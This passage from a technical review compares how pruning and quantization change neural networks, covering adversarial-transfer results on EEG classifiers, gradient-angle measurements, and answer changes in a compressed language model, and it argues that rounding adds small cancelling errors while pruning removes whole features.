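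| 8-bit PTQ | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| 8-bit QAT | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The last column gives the cosine between the input gradients of the original and compressed networks on clean signals. These cosines correspond to angles of about 23 degrees after pruning and 4 degrees after rounding. Because the gradients were taken at the signals rather than at the boundary, these are not angles between the boundaries. The second architecture showed the same pattern, and pruning weakened transfer for all nine people in both directions.

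The practical effect is small. Perturbations crafted on the original network left the pruned EEGNet about 1.3 points more accurate than direct attacks did, compared with 0.2 points for the PTQ version. Direct attacks alone would not have revealed this difference, because the pruned and quantized networks were equally easy to fool that way. Rehman and Shafique also ran their quantized networks on a small edge computer, using 8-bit arithmetic where possible, and 95 to 98% of the predictions matched those of the simulated versions.

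There is less evidence on how adversarial perturbations transfer after filter pruning. In Jordao and Pedrini's experiments, the original and filter-pruned networks each resisted perturbations made for the other better than those made for itself, but the pruned network had also been fine-tuned for 200 epochs. Testing transfer on a network with deleted filters and no retraining would show how much of that difference comes from deletion.

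### Many small errors or one lost feature?

One possible explanation is that rounding adds small errors to nearly every weight, while filter pruning removes whole features, the patterns that individual filters detect. The small errors might largely cancel out, but nothing replaces a lost feature until the network is retrained. Kim and colleagues' theory similarly models rounding as noise centred on a layer's original output, and deleting a layer as losing its entire output.

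Suppose 100 features each contribute 0.05 to a score gap of 5. If rounding gives each contribution an independent error of about 0.016, the errors partly cancel and the gap typically changes by 0.16. Deleting ten of the features causes about the same total squared error but lowers the gap by 0.5, because all ten losses have the same sign. If the ten features had instead pushed the gap up or down at random, deleting them would also typically change it by about 0.16, so the larger change comes from the errors not canceling rather than from how many there are.

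The explanation also predicts that deletion should affect inputs more unevenly than rounding. Removing a filter that detects fur should affect photographs of cats much more than photographs of trucks, while rounding disturbs both. *Sirius-Tiamat* gives some support for this for text. Rounding the weights to 3 bits and removing a tenth of the feed-forward units each lowered the typical margin by between 1 and 2, but the margins of individual questions varied more around the general trend after removal (standard deviation 3.4) than after rounding (2.5). Removal also changed slightly more answers (18.3% compared with 15.3%).

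The same study tested both scattered and concentrated deletion. Setting the smallest 10% of individual weights to zero changed 2.8% of answers. Removing 10% of the feed-forward units changed 18.3%, although those units contained only about 5% of the model's parameters. Part of the difference is due to whole units including large weights as well as small ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing a feature.

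Gradient directions in the brain-signal networks also fit the explanation. Fine-tuning alone is unlikely to have caused the 23-degree turn after weight pruning, because the QAT network also had extra training and its gradient turned by only about 4 degrees. When 30% of the weights were pruned, the gradient turned by about 8 degrees. However, weight pruning doesn't necessarily remove whole features, so the number of weights removed seems to matter even when they are scattered.

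At low bit-widths, quantization can also delete weights by rounding them to zero. This happened to a large part of Zhao and colleagues' 4-bit networks, because their format has steps of 1/8 and any weight smaller than 1/16 in magnitude rounds to zero. They describe the effect as similar to pruning. The idea that quantization causes small errors while pruning removes features is therefore more plausible at 8 bits than at 4, at least for a quantizer as coarse as theirs.

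Even 8-bit rounding can do serious damage, and most of it can come from one part of the network. *Sirius-Tiamat* rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits, which changed 30% of the answers. Keeping one type of matrix, the output projection of the feed-forward blocks, in full precision reduced this to 2.9%. The suspected cause is that a few very large activations entering those matrices widened the rounding steps, though the paper did not inspect the activations. If so, the smaller activations beside them would have lost most of their detail, much as if rounding had deleted those features.
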